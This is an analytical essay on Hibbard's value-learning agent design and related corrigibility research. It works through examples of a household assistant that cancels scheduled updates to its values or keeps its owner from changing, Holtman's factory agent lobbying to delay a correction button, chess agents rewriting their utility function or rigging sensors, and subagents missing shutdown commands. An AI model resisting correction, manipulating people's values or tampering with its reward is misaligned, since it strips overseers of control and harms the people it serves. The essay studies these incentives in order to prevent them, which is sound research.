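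Ye and colleagues tested something closer to what Hibbard's judges have to do. They made language-model twins of 710 people who had taken part in recorded video calls with strangers. Each twin received the person's age, sex, education and personality ratings, along with excerpts from the person's other calls. They then compared the twin's liking rating for a conversation partner, on a scale from 1 to 7, with the person's own rating of the same partner.

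The twins' simulated conversations helped predict which pairs would get along. But the twins' individual ratings correlated with their owners' ratings at only 0.23 to 0.24. The twins correctly picked which of two people had liked the other more in 53 to 54 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their ratings were also lower, averaging about 4.4 compared with 6.0 for the people.

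When Ye and colleagues told the twins their owners' average past rating, the twins' average rose to 5.71, but the twins mostly anchored on that number. When they were given another person's history instead, the correlation between their ratings and their owners' fell to nearly zero. A small statistical model trained on several hundred other real calls was somewhat better at turning the twins' impressions into predicted ratings.

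These twins are a weak version of Hibbard's proposal. They ran on a fairly small open model and learned about their owners from a few calls and questionnaires, whereas his observer would watch people for as long as its designers liked. The results therefore don't rule out his judges, but they do show that a model can imitate a person's conversation without reproducing her judgment. That matters for his design because its actor obtains ratings by conversation. Training on real ratings improved the results, which also points to a gap in the design, since no one has real ratings of distant futures to train on.

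Errors about individuals might matter less if they canceled out across a population. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 behavioral studies with digital twins and found that twins can reproduce average human effects but give little information about which people differ from the average. Twins might therefore be good enough for estimating a plain average of ratings.

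A model whose errors cancel out in the plain average can still be wrong about the weighted average that Hibbard prefers. Suppose two people would rate a future 0.2 and 0.8, but the model predicts 0.5 for both. The plain average is 0.5 in both cases. With the function f used above, the true score is (0.28 + 0.88)/2 = 0.58, while the model gives 0.625. The actor overrates the future because the model misses that one person would be miserable, and the weighting was meant to help that person. In a household with one owner, no one else's error can offset an error in predicting the owner's rating.

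The actor's search makes such errors more harmful. Hibbard does not discuss this, but an agent that picks the highest-rated of many futures will tend to pick one that the model overrates. Suppose an assistant compares 1,000 ways of running the house, all of which the owner would rate 0.5, and the model wrongly predicts 0.9 for ten of them. The assistant will choose one of those ten, even though the model is right about the other 990 and nobody has tampered with the judge.

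## Updating the values on a schedule, and why the agent may cancel the update

To keep the values from going out of date, Hibbard fixes the judges during each decision but updates them between decisions. Periodically, "perhaps at every time step," the agent takes its whole history so far as the new h_m, learns a new model from it, and works out people's values again. An agent that started in 1700 would at first use the values of people in 1700, and fifty years later those of people in 1750. People would never rate an action that had already changed them.

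The list of judges must also be updated. Hibbard suggests that the people already on it decide by consensus whom to add, so that beings created in new ways could join if they deserve a say. He avoids removing anyone, even people who have already died. Such removals seem harmless because the agent doesn't count on them when it plans, but its program would then remove people whom its plans treat as permanent zeros. The scheduled update of values creates the same mismatch between plans and program, with larger consequences.

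### Why an ideal agent keeps its utility function

An agent is less likely to get what it values today if it will pursue something else tomorrow. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-directed systems will therefore tend to protect their goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists goal preservation, self-improvement and resource acquisition as aims that agents with very different final goals would share. It allows for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that it always honors contracts, because others will then be more willing to deal with it.

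Hibbard's Proposition 8.1 is a mathematical version of the argument. At each step, his self-modifying agent chooses both an action and the policy that will make its next choice. A policy is a complete rule for choosing, so an agent that changes its utility function also changes its policy. The value of a policy π after a history h is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′)

where a′ and π′ are the action and the next policy that π picks, and ha′ is the history with that action added. The value after an action is an average over the observations that might follow. The optimal agent, π*, picks the pair with the highest value. If keeping π* ties with replacing it, the agent keeps it, since there is no point in going to the trouble of a change that gains nothing.

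Hibbard proves by contradiction that π* never replaces itself. Suppose that after some history the agent takes action a′ and switches to a different policy π′. Because of the rule about ties, π′ must be worth strictly more than π* after that action. The action leads to the same observations with the same probabilities under both policies, so π′ must be worth more after at least one observation. The utility at that moment is the same for both policies, so π′ must go on to make a better choice than π* would. But π* makes the best available choice after every history, so no such π′ can exist.

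The proof works because the agent scores both futures with the same function, its old utility function u. A new utility function might be much easier to satisfy, but that does not raise the score of the future in which the agent adopts it.

The proposition assumes that the agent has enough computing power to evaluate its equations exactly and that the environment affects it only through its observations. No real machine meets these conditions, and Hibbard accepts that the result does not apply to agents that only approximately maximize utility. The result shows what an agent has reason to do, but it is much weaker evidence of what any particular machine will do.

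Hibbard makes an exception for the agent's model of the world. An agent cannot use its old model's predictions about the future to tell whether a new model is more accurate. It has to check the new model against its history, so Hibbard makes relearning the model a fixed part of the agent's program. But his utility function is calculated from the model, so every improvement to the model also changes the utility function, even if nobody's values have changed.

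### What the agent gains by canceling

Hibbard points out that his proof does not cover scheduled updates. It concerns changes that the agent chooses because they raise its utility, whereas the program carries out a scheduled update whether or not the current utility function favors it. The agent cannot decline the update when it arrives, but Hibbard warns that it might remove the updates from its own program beforehand if it calculates that this would best serve its current utility function.

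Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote about one case of it in 2015, called it "motivated value selection." Hibbard prefers the broader name because the problem isn't limited to values. For example, an agent that maximizes utility subject to a constraint has a reason to remove the constraint.

Suppose that the household assistant will run the house for ten years and is due to adopt its owner's new values after year five. By her present values, a year of the present plan is worth 1, and a year of what the updated assistant would do is worth 0.2. Ignoring discounting, the two courses compare as follows:

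- With the update: 5 × 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 6
- With the update canceled: 10 × 1 = 10

The assistant gains 4 by canceling, so it would give up almost four years of useful work to cancel if it had to. Even a one-year delay is worth 0.8. Discounting at γ = 0.9 a year reduces the gain from canceling to about 1.9. By the owner's later values, the updated plan might be worth 1 a year and the old plan 0.2, so canceling would lose her as much as the assistant gains. The assistant's calculation leaves those values out because she doesn't judge by them yet.

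More frequent updates would not help. Suppose the owner's values drift steadily and the assistant updates every year, so that the ten years are worth 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1 by her first-year values, for a total of 5.5. If the assistant cancels the updates at the start, each year is worth 1 and the total is 10, a gain of 4.5. Each update is small, but the assistant judges the whole drift by the values it has now.

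Hibbard recommends that designers leave out every action that edits the program, but he doesn't think this is enough. The agent could still build another machine to perform "brain surgery" on it, and he thinks such indirect routes are too complex and subtle for a simple filter to catch. He concludes that designers have to remove the agent's motive to edit the program.

### Keeping people as they are

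The assistant can also defeat the update without touching its program, for example by steering the owner away from new friends or from any book that might change her mind. If she still has her present values after year five, the update will run on time and change nothing, and the ten years will again be worth 10.

An agent with fixed judges already has one reason to prevent people from changing, because changed people act differently. The schedule adds another, because if the owner changes, a later update will redirect the assistant. In the example, the assistant gains 4 by keeping her as she is, even if she never does anything in the house herself.

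In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that delays a correction by lobbying the people who will make it. The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. People slowly turn against petrol cars and eventually press a button, after which each new petrol car is worth −2. If the agent leaves them alone, they press it at the end of step six. But the agent can build nine petrol cars in a step and use its remaining capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

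In one set of runs, each step of lobbying moved the button press by 0.6 of a step. By lobbying for a delay, the agent loses one petrol car, worth 2, but gains 6 because it earns the petrol rate of 20 per step instead of the electric rate of 10 for another 0.6 of a step. The agent lobbied for delay, although it switched to electric cars as soon as people pressed the button. An agent can therefore obey every correction it receives and still work to postpone it beforehand. Holtman's agent predicts its small world perfectly and does not learn, so the simulation shows what optimal planning implies but provides little evidence about how quickly a trained system would discover lobbying.

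Hibbard considered the schedule again when he designed his self-modeling agent. He wrote the judges' date as k(t), which moves forward as time t passes, and found the same conflict. The agent's definition moves the date, but the agent chooses its actions as if the date will stay fixed. Taking people's values from just before each action would let the agent learn how those values evolve, but would also bring back the incentive to modify people.

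### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Whether an agent cancels its update depends on how it values a future in which its values have changed. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) compared three ways an agent might value such a future. They deliberately exaggerated the agent's powers by letting it adopt any utility function at any step, so that an agent that is safe under these conditions should also be safe when it has fewer opportunities to change itself.

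A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment, so its best course is to adopt a function that gives everything the maximum score of 1. In one example, an agent playing chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with the constant 1. Once it does so, it has no reason to play well. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving and stopping anyone from restoring the old function.

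An ignorant agent evaluates the future with its current utility function, but assumes that modifying itself won't change how it makes choices. It is therefore indifferent to self-modification. It won't seek out a new goal, but it may damage its own circuits as a side effect of its actions, because it doesn't foresee that the damage will affect its later choices.

A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it correctly predicts how it will behave after a change. It doesn't type the command, because it foresees that its later self would lose at chess.

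In the household example, the three agents value the update differently. The table is based on the assumptions that the updated plan would score 1 a year under the updated values and that the hedonistic agent foresees its later plan.

| Agent | Values that score years 6–10 after an update | Plan it expects in those years | Total with update | Total without update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Updated | Updated | 10 | 10 |
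| Ignorant | Present | Present | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | Present | Updated | 6 | 10 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to cancel the update. The hedonistic agent accepts it but still has the original corruption problem. If the updated plan would score only 0.7 under the updated values, the hedonistic agent would gain by making the owner easier to please before the update.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that, judged by a realistic agent's first utility function, every policy the agent adopts will choose as well as its first policy did. This improves on Hibbard's 2012 proposition, which relied on the rule that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain. Without that rule, Hibbard's argument shows that some optimal policy doesn't modify itself, but not that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes. The weaker statement is also true of ignorant agents, which may still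 wreck themselves. The stronger theorem covers only the situations that the agent actually reaches, and it doesn't rule out the chess agent rewriting the chess program to report wins.

In the 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of its changes and judges them by its current utility function. "Harmless" here is judged by the agent's initial utility function, and they acknowledge that if that function isn't what people want, a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct it. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns people's values, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. The household assistant cancels its update because of the same foresight that stops the chess agent from typing the command.

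### Planning as if the update will never come

In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues look for an agent that has no wish to change its goal and doesn't resist when other people change it. They start from current-reward-function optimization. Let R(S_t; Θ_t) be the reward for the state of the world at time t under the reward function in force at that time. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent making a decision at time k tries to maximize the sum of

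R(S_t; Θ_t)

over all later times t. A current-reward-function agent maximizes the sum of

R(S_t; Θ_k)

instead, so the function in force at the time of the decision scores the whole future.

The agent may still pursue different things at different times. In Everitt and colleagues' grid world, an agent whose reward function first rewards rocks and later diamonds may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then have to clear them out. They call this time-inconsistency and distinguish two ways of dealing with it.

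Some agents, like the grid-world agent that avoids the user, account for later changes to their reward function when they plan. In 2016 these were called realistic agents. Others, like the agent that lets the user correct it, ignore such changes and plan as if their current reward function will never change. Everitt and colleagues take this idea from Orseau and Armstrong's (2016) work on safely interruptible agents.

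In the household example, an assistant that ignores later changes expects 10 whether or not the update goes ahead, so it has no reason to cancel it. The calculation is almost the same as the ignorant agent's. The 2016 paper treats the resulting indifference as a hazard, because the agent won't protect itself from accidental damage, while the later paper treats it as a way to keep the agent open to correction. Everitt and colleagues accept the trade-off and say the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

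Hibbard's actor seems to be an agent of this second kind. Its planning equations assume that it will choose every later action to maximize the current utility function, so an actor that followed them exactly would plan as if no update were coming. Proposition 8.1 instead concerns an agent that predicts what its successor would do. Hibbard's warning about canceled updates therefore applies to an actor that has learned to predict its own later behavior and uses that prediction, as a capable one probably would unless its designers prevented it.

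An agent that ignores the coming update also wastes work. The assistant might spend year five laying a floor that it will tear up in year six. An agent that foresaw the change could have chosen a floor that suited both sets of values, but it would also have seen what it could gain by canceling the update.

Everitt and colleagues' results on reward tampering depend on assumptions about the reward function. For agents that ignore later changes to the function, they assume that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world regardless of which reward function is in force at the time. For agents that plan around changes, they also assume that the function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

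Human values don't meet the first of these assumptions, because people act on their values. Even an assistant that ignores its own updates therefore has a reason to keep its owner out of the garden.

### Paying the agent to accept the update

Armstrong's indifference method works on an agent that does foresee the update. It adds a payment to the agent's utility if the update goes ahead, just large enough to make up for what the agent expects to lose. The payment is only a number in the agent's calculation, so nobody has to supply anything. In the household example it is 4:

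- With the update: 6 + 4 = 10
- With the update canceled: 10

If the compensating reward is exact, the assistant no longer gains by canceling the update or by hurrying it along. With a reward of 3 it would still cancel, and with a reward of 5 it would try to make sure the update happened, whether or not the owner's values had changed.

Holtman found the same sensitivity in the car factory. When he raised the post-press reward for an electric car from 1 to 2, a step of production was worth 20 both before and after the button press, and the agent stopped lobbying. When he raised it to 2.5, the agent lobbied for an earlier press.

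Designers could not fix the size of the compensating reward in advance, because it depends on when the update comes and how far people's values have moved. If people chose it at the time of the update, the agent could lobby them over it. Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate the compensating reward itself when the update happens. If the household update came after year three, the compensating reward would be 7 × 0.8 = 5.6. If the owner's values had moved less, so that the new plan scored 0.6 a year by her old values, an update after year five would need a compensating reward of only 2. In each case the total is 10.

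A payment calculated this way also removes the assistant's reason to protect its later plan by keeping the owner's values from changing, because the payment covers any difference a change would make. The assistant also gains nothing by giving her values that are easier to satisfy, since it ends up with 10 whatever the new values are.

The payment does not cover the effects of what she does herself. Suppose that once she takes up gardening, the unfinished housework lowers the value of each year by 0.1, judged by her old values, whatever the assistant does. If she changes in year five, the remaining five years are worth 4.5 by those values even without an update, so the payment only brings the total up to 9.5. Keeping her out of the garden yields 10, so the assistant still has an incentive of 0.5 to do so.

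Updating an agent may also leave its subagents unchanged. Everitt, Lea and Hutter describe an agent that creates subagents to help with its task, for example by running copies of its program on other computers. If people then shut down the original, the copies may never receive the command. An agent that is indifferent to an update has no obvious reason to build helpers that will accept updates. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for corrigibility, which means not resisting authorized changes to one's goals, including that any subagents and successors should also obey shutdown commands. According to Holtman, they proved that none of the designs they considered met this requirement, and concluded that the problem was wide open.

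Holtman claims to meet all five requirements with a safety layer that his agent has an incentive to protect. His proof covers what he calls non-hostile universes, and he does not resolve how to make the agent fail gracefully if an attacker breaks the layer. He also mentions a later paper of his, which describes an agent that provably meets all the requirements but is still less corrigible than people would want.

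An indifferent assistant also has no reason to care whether the new values are really the owner's. Suppose a salesman talks her into wanting a house full of gadgets the week before the update. The assistant receives its compensating reward and starts buying gadgets, just as it would have started gardening if she had come to love gardens on her own.

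## The self-modeling agent and its filter on changes to human values

An agent has a reason to cancel a scheduled update to its values, because it judges its whole future by its present ones. In January 2015, at a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, Hibbard presented a self-modeling agent. This agent scores its past actions, learns to predict such scores, and takes the action with the highest predicted score, rather than calculating the future step by step.

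### Learning from its own scores

The self-modeling framework also addresses a problem about self-improvement. An agent can't use its limited computing power to work out, in real time, what it would do with more. But it can learn from experience how its results improve as its resources grow. Hibbard gives the example of chess, where Ferreira found an approximate relationship between a program's rating and its search depth. People can use that relationship to predict how well a stronger program will play before anyone builds it.

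At time t, the agent does the following:

1. It gives each past action a score, ov_t(i), where i is the step at which it took the action. The score adds up the discounted utility of every step from i to the present.
2. It writes each score into its history, next to the observation from the same step.
3. It finds the program that best explains this enlarged history. Since the program has to account for the scores as well as the observations, it models the agent's own scoring along with the world.
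4. For each action it could take next, it uses the program to predict how likely each possible score is, and averages them.
5. It takes the action with the highest average.

The formula for the score is

ov_t(i) = Σ γ^(j−i) u(h_j) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

where the sum runs over every step j from i to t. The division makes up for the fact that recent actions have had less time to show results. Suppose that γ is 0.5 and that an action brings utilities of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 over three steps. The discounted sum is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0, and dividing by 0.875 gives about 1.14. A constant utility of 1 would score 2.

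The agent recalculates the scores as time passes. After one step, the same action would have scored 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, as if a utility of 0.4 continued forever. An action whose benefits arrive late therefore scores lower at first than it does later.

Hibbard compares the design to DeepMind's Atari player, which learned to play video games from their scores. Like that program, his agent needs experience with an action, or a similar one, before it can predict the result. In his book, Hibbard therefore adds a training stage between the observer and the free agent. During this stage, designers force the agent to try self-improvements and to protect itself from damage, so that it learns how these affect its scores.

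### Whose values score an action?

To make the scores depend on human values, Hibbard replaces the utility function in the formula with his three-argument function:

pv_t(i, l, k) = Σ γ^(j−i) u(h_l, h_k, h_j) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

As before, i is the step of the action and j runs from i to t. The agent learns its model of the world from the history up to l, and the people alive at date k do the judging. Designers have to choose l and k, and Hibbard finds a problem with each of the two obvious choices.

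They could set both l and k to i − 1, so that the people who existed just before an action judge it. If the household assistant looks back from day 100, the owner of day 19 judges what it did on day 20, and the owner of day 59 judges what it did on day 60. From these scores, the model can learn that the judges change over time and learn to predict values that evolve with them. But Hibbard says this choice also gives the agent an incentive to modify people so that they give higher ratings.

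Alternatively, designers could fix l at m, the date when the observer's model was first good enough, and set k to a date k(t) that moves forward with t. For example, on day 100, the owner of day 90 might judge everything the assistant has done. On day 110, the owner of day 100 would judge it all again. The model cannot learn any connection between actions and changes in the judges, because the same judge scores every action in the record. But it learns to predict that the judge will stay the same, while the agent's program keeps replacing her. The agent may then try to stop its program from moving the date, which is the same problem as the canceled update.

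Hibbard takes the first choice and adds a filter that gives a score of zero to actions that make people easier to please.

### The filter and its three conditions

The filter compares two judgments of the same events. If p stands for the step just before the action, so that p = i − 1, the difference between the judgments is

δ_t(p, n) = pv_t(i, p, n) − pv_t(i, p, p)

The first term is the rating given by the people of some later date n, and the second is the rating given by the people who existed just before the action. Both groups rate the same stretch of history, with the same discounting and model of the world. If δ is positive, the later people rate that history higher than the earlier people do. Hibbard treats this increase as the part of the rating that comes from changing people's values.

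The filter has to turn all these differences, one for each date since the action, into a single verdict. Hibbard offers three conditions and leaves designers to choose one:

- **Condition 1:** δ is zero or less at every date.
- **Condition 2:** the sum of the δ's is zero or less, so their average is too.
- **Condition 3:** the sum of (n − i + 1) × δ is zero or less. The first date counts once, the second twice, the third three times, and so on.

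An action that meets the chosen condition keeps the score the earlier people gave it. Any other action scores zero. Condition 1 is the strictest, since a series of δ's that meets it also meets the other two. The table shows which conditions each of three series meets.

| δ at three dates after the action | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3, −0.2, −0.2 | Fails | Passes (−0.1) | Passes (−0.7) |
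| −0.3, 0, +0.2 | Fails | Passes (−0.1) | Fails (+0.3) |
| +0.5, −0.1, −0.2 | Fails | Fails (+0.2) | Passes (−0.3) |

The first series might come from flattery that the owner enjoys for a day and then resents. In the second, she dislikes a change at first and gradually comes to like it. Condition 2 lets the second series through because her early annoyance outweighs her later contentment, so an assistant could offset some lasting manipulation by annoying her first. Condition 3 rejects the second series because it gives more weight to later dates. The same weighting lets through the third series, in which a strong but brief effect gives way to mild regret.

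Hibbard describes Condition 3 as requiring a regression line fitted to the δ's to slope downward. An ordinary regression line can start at any height, but his formula gives the slope of a line that must pass through zero at the date just before the action. This restriction is sensible because δ is zero at that date by definition, but it changes whether some actions pass. For example, if persuasion gradually wears off, with δ's of +0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, an ordinary line slopes downward and the action would pass. Under the formula, the weighted sum is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0, so the line slopes upward and the action fails. Anyone building the agent should follow the formula instead of the description.

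### Does corruption pay?

Hibbard does not work through any examples, but applying his equations to the household assistant shows that the incentive to corrupt people is less direct than he suggests. With l and k both set to i − 1, the equations use the ratings of the owner as she was before the action. She rates the housework 0.7, the gardening lesson 0.5 and her own indifference to the mess 0.1, so her later contentment adds nothing to the score of the action that produced it.

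Making the owner indifferent does raise the scores of later actions, since she will judge those too. But the agent only compares predicted scores for its next action, so it has no reason to make her indifferent today so that tomorrow's action will score well. The agent can favor corruption only if its model wrongly attributes the effect of an easy judge to an action. Hibbard may have had this in mind, since he claims that the other choice of dates has the advantage that the model cannot learn such a correlation.

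Suppose each day the assistant either cleans or talks the owner out of minding the mess. The effect of the talk lasts one day unless the assistant repeats it. With γ at 0, each score is a single rating. An ordinary owner rates a clean house 0.7 and a messy one 0.1, while an indifferent owner rates both 1.0. If the same judge, ordinary or indifferent, rates both options on the same day, cleaning therefore scores at least as high as talking.

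A crude model might ignore who is judging and simply average the past scores for each action. If the assistant had picked its actions at random, cleaning would average 0.85 and talking 0.55. But suppose it repeats the previous day's action nine times out of ten:

- Cleaning averages 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.73.
- Talking averages 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91.

Talking appears better now, because on most days when the assistant talked, it had also talked the day before and the owner was already indifferent. An assistant that learned this way could keep the habit indefinitely.

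Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, produced this kind of error in an experiment. Their agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by half a point and raises its reward on the next step by one point. They set the discount factor to 0, so the agent is meant to maximize only its immediate reward and should never cooperate.

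One of the methods they tested was Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. The agent usually took the action with the higher estimate and occasionally acted at random. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. When it cooperated, it had usually cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperation seemed to yield roughly as much reward as defection.

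That agent could not observe the state it was in, whereas Hibbard's model receives the whole history. A good enough model could learn that the scores depend on the owner's condition, and would then predict no benefit from talking. Hibbard suggests ways to steer the model toward the right explanation. The agent favors shorter programs, so designers can supply ready-made functions, including the procedure that calculates human values, and a program that uses them will be shorter than one that spells them out. But he doesn't want to require these functions, since the model might find better methods. The agent also has to approximate its equations, so it might end up with a crude average.

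The filter does little to correct the habit. When the assistant talks to an ordinary owner, δ is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, so that talk scores zero. But when she is already indifferent, another talk doesn't change her. The filter compares her just before and just after the talk, so δ is 0 and the talk keeps its score of 1.0. The average for talking falls only from 0.91 to 0.90, still well above the 0.73 for cleaning.

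Hibbard's conditions require checking later dates, which makes the problem worse. The difference δ includes every change in people between the action and date n, whether or not the action caused it. Suppose the assistant cleans for nine days and then, on the tenth, makes the owner permanently indifferent. From that day on, she rates the nine clean days 1.0 instead of 0.7. Each of those cleanings then has a positive δ, fails all three conditions and drops to zero, just like the talk. Everything the assistant does from the eleventh day on scores 1.0, whether it cleans or not.

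The record then contains ten zeros followed by perfect scores, and the scores don't show that the talk was worse than the cleaning. A model that reproduced the whole calculation could still predict that cleaning keeps its score when nobody later changes the owner. A rougher model would learn mainly that scores are low before the owner becomes indifferent and high afterward.

Krueger and colleagues tried to keep their agents from learning such correlations by moving each one between copies of the environment, so that it rarely encountered the effects of its own earlier actions. This brought the unwanted behavior close to normal levels in their simple tests, but it did not work well in a simulated news recommender. Household assistants could likewise rotate among homes. But if they all ran the same program, the previous assistant would probably have behaved the same way, and the new one would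 still find an indifferent owner.

### Lessons and changes of mind

Under the filter, the housework in the original household table keeps its 0.7. Making the owner indifferent and teaching her something new both score zero, because each leaves her later self more pleased with the result. The assistant would have chosen the housework even without the filter. The filter changes its choice when she already wants to learn. If she would rate the gardening lesson 0.8 beforehand and 0.9 afterward, the assistant would ordinarily teach her. The filter, with a δ of 0.1, reduces the lesson's score to zero, even though she wanted it.

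Hibbard calls education and poverty reduction major drivers of change in human values and expects an AI that serves people to provide both. But his filter would give a score of zero to any schooling that made people appreciate the resulting world more. It would allow schooling that made them more critical, and even an action that left the owner bitter about a house she used to like, because it only penalizes changes that make people easier to please.

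The filter also applies to everyone's ratings combined. Suppose two people live in the house and Hibbard's agent uses a plain average. If the assistant makes one of them more content by 0.4 while the other becomes less content by 0.4 for unrelated reasons, the average doesn't change and the manipulation passes the filter.

People also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. A friend may get the owner interested in gardening, so that she now rates a half-tidy house with a garden 0.9 instead of 0.5. The filter compares her earlier and later ratings, whatever caused the change, so the assistant's recent actions all score zero. If the assistant had kept the friend away and the house clean, it would have scored 0.7. An agent that learned to predict this would have a reason to keep people from changing, which is one of the problems the moving date was supposed to solve.

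Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing an agent's incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer removing the incentive, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. Hibbard also aims to remove the incentive, but his filter can give the agent a reason to preserve people's preferences.

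Researchers who try to limit an agent's side effects have met the same difficulty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), for instance, reports that an agent penalized according to how far the world has moved from its starting state interferes with changes it did not cause. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this work, calls this the interference problem.

One remedy is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. If the comparison assumes that the agent never acted at all, then according to *Low impact agency*, it encourages the agent to reverse its past actions as far as possible, whatever harm that does. For example, an assistant that had taught its owner to garden might try to make her forget. The comparison can instead start from the previous step, so that it covers only the latest action.

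Hibbard's filter could use the second version. The assistant would compare the owner after its action with the owner its model predicts if it had done nothing that day, rather than with the owner before the action. In the gardening friend example, the owner takes up gardening either way, so the assistant's actions keep their scores. In the repeated talk example, she would have minded the mess again without the talk, so the difference is 0.9 and the talk scores zero, as it should.

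This would correct mistakes in both directions, but it has its own problems. Nobody can observe how the owner would have turned out if the assistant had done nothing, so nobody can check the model's prediction directly. It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means for an assistant that cooks her dinner every night. And the gardening lesson would still score zero if she would never have learned gardening otherwise, because the comparison identifies what the assistant caused, not whether she would approve of it.

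### The update again

Hibbard argues that his agent avoids the conflict over updates because it learns how human values enter its scores, including the fact that the judges change. No step in its program then conflicts with what the model has learned. He claims only that this makes the agent less likely to modify itself.

Even that may be too optimistic. The judges change from one action to the next, but a single set of judges scores all the later consequences of each action. In the ten-year household example, canceling the update was worth 10 by the owner's present values and allowing it was worth 6. If the assistant can cancel future changes of judge, the present owner scores that action too, and she prefers the ten years that follow from it. The filter doesn't rule this out, because canceling an update makes nobody easier to please. An agent that predicts its scores accurately would therefore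 still have a reason to cancel the update.

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) expect that agents that use a new estimate of the right utility function at each step will resist learning for the same reason. They propose a different filter, for an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. Suppose a chess agent thinks its designers are twice as likely to want it to avoid losing as to want it to lose. Losing is worth −1 if they want it to avoid losing and +1 if they want it to lose, and a neutral position is worth 0 in both cases. Without a filter, the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1. A reward of 1 for losing is possible only if the designers want it to lose, so the agent becomes certain that they do and values the plan at 1.

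Everitt and Hutter allow only actions for which the agent's forecast of its reward matches what its beliefs about the utility function imply. The agent is certain that the rigged sensor will report 1, but it believes losing has only a one-in-three chance of earning 1, so the plan is not allowed. Among the allowed actions, losing is worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

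The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. The filter only stops it from choosing an action that it expects, on average, to push its beliefs in a particular direction. In Everitt and Hutter's example, deciding to look in a refrigerator shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. They also tested the filter in a small simulation with 20 possible states, some of which distorted the reward signal. An ordinary reinforcement learner always picked a distortion that gave it the maximum reward, while under most settings the filter left only undistorted states to choose from.

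Hibbard's filter can rule out learning. This one doesn't, but it solves an easier problem, because its results cover a single action and assume a true utility function that the action cannot change. The filter would stop the household assistant from rigging the evidence about what its owner wants, but it cannot represent the assistant changing what she wants.

Other researchers have largely overlooked Hibbard's filter, and there appears to be no published reply to it. Everitt and Hutter cite his 2012 work on model-based utility functions, but not the 2015 paper. Everitt and colleagues also cite the 2012 work in their 2018 literature review, when they discuss the corruption of reward learning. In their later paper on reward tampering, they thank Hibbard for his help, but the only work of his they discuss is the one from 2012.

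### Estimating the probability of failure

Hibbard's filter gives a score of zero to past actions that made people easier to please, but the agent chooses its next action by predicting a score. Whether the agent avoids corruption therefore depends on how well its model generalizes from the past to the future. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that the model would generalize well. He wrote that designers might have to rely on "statistical confidence levels rather than logical proofs" because practical AI systems were likely to depend on statistical learning.

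An agent that has never manipulated anyone has no such zeros in its history to learn from. Designers could supply examples in the training stage, but only by making the agent manipulate real people, which Hibbard does not suggest. Mild examples might also prepare the agent poorly for more powerful methods of manipulation that it discovers later.

In his book, Hibbard makes a more general case for estimating the probability of failure. He cites Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, who argue that building AI above the human level without a provably safe design risks disaster. He answers that no agent in the real world can be proved safe. Such an agent has limited observations and computing power, and must start from arbitrary assumptions about which environments are likely. Even a correct proof about its behavior would rest on a model of the world that is only probably right. Systems that reason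 by logical deduction would have many of the same problems, because they too run on physical machines that other agents could attack.

He proposes to estimate the errors in the observer's model, work out how far they could distort the predicted human values, and let the agent act only when the errors fall below a set threshold. He also admits that his whole proposal combines eight separate parts, and that he expects anything that complex to contain errors.

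Estimating how often an assistant fails is a reasonable aim, but it takes a lot of evidence. To be 95 percent confident that an assistant corrupts its owner in fewer than one action in a million, testers would need to observe about three million actions without a failure. At 1,000 actions a day, that would take roughly eight years in one household. If the true rate were one in a million, assistants in a million such households would produce about 1,000 failures a day.

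The calculation also assumes that the tested actions resemble the later ones. Hibbard's agent is supposed to increase its own abilities, so testers could infer little from a clean early record about what it might do once it became much more persuasive. And they would need a reliable way to recognize failures. If they used Hibbard's own filter, they would count the gardening lesson the owner asked for as a failure and miss the daily talks that keep her indifferent to the mess.

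## An agent that learns its goal by asking people

After people give ratings, Hibbard's filter tries to remove the part that came from changing those people. Another approach is to leave the agent's goal open. The agent considers several candidate goals, treats what people say and do as evidence about which one is right, and acts on what it has learned so far. Such an agent seems to have no reason to manipulate people, because a flattered or frightened person gives poor evidence, but this depends on how it infers a goal from that evidence.

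### Where influence enters

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent of this kind. As the forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and rules for updating it from the interaction history. It values an action a as

Σ P(h | a) Σ P(U | h) U(h)

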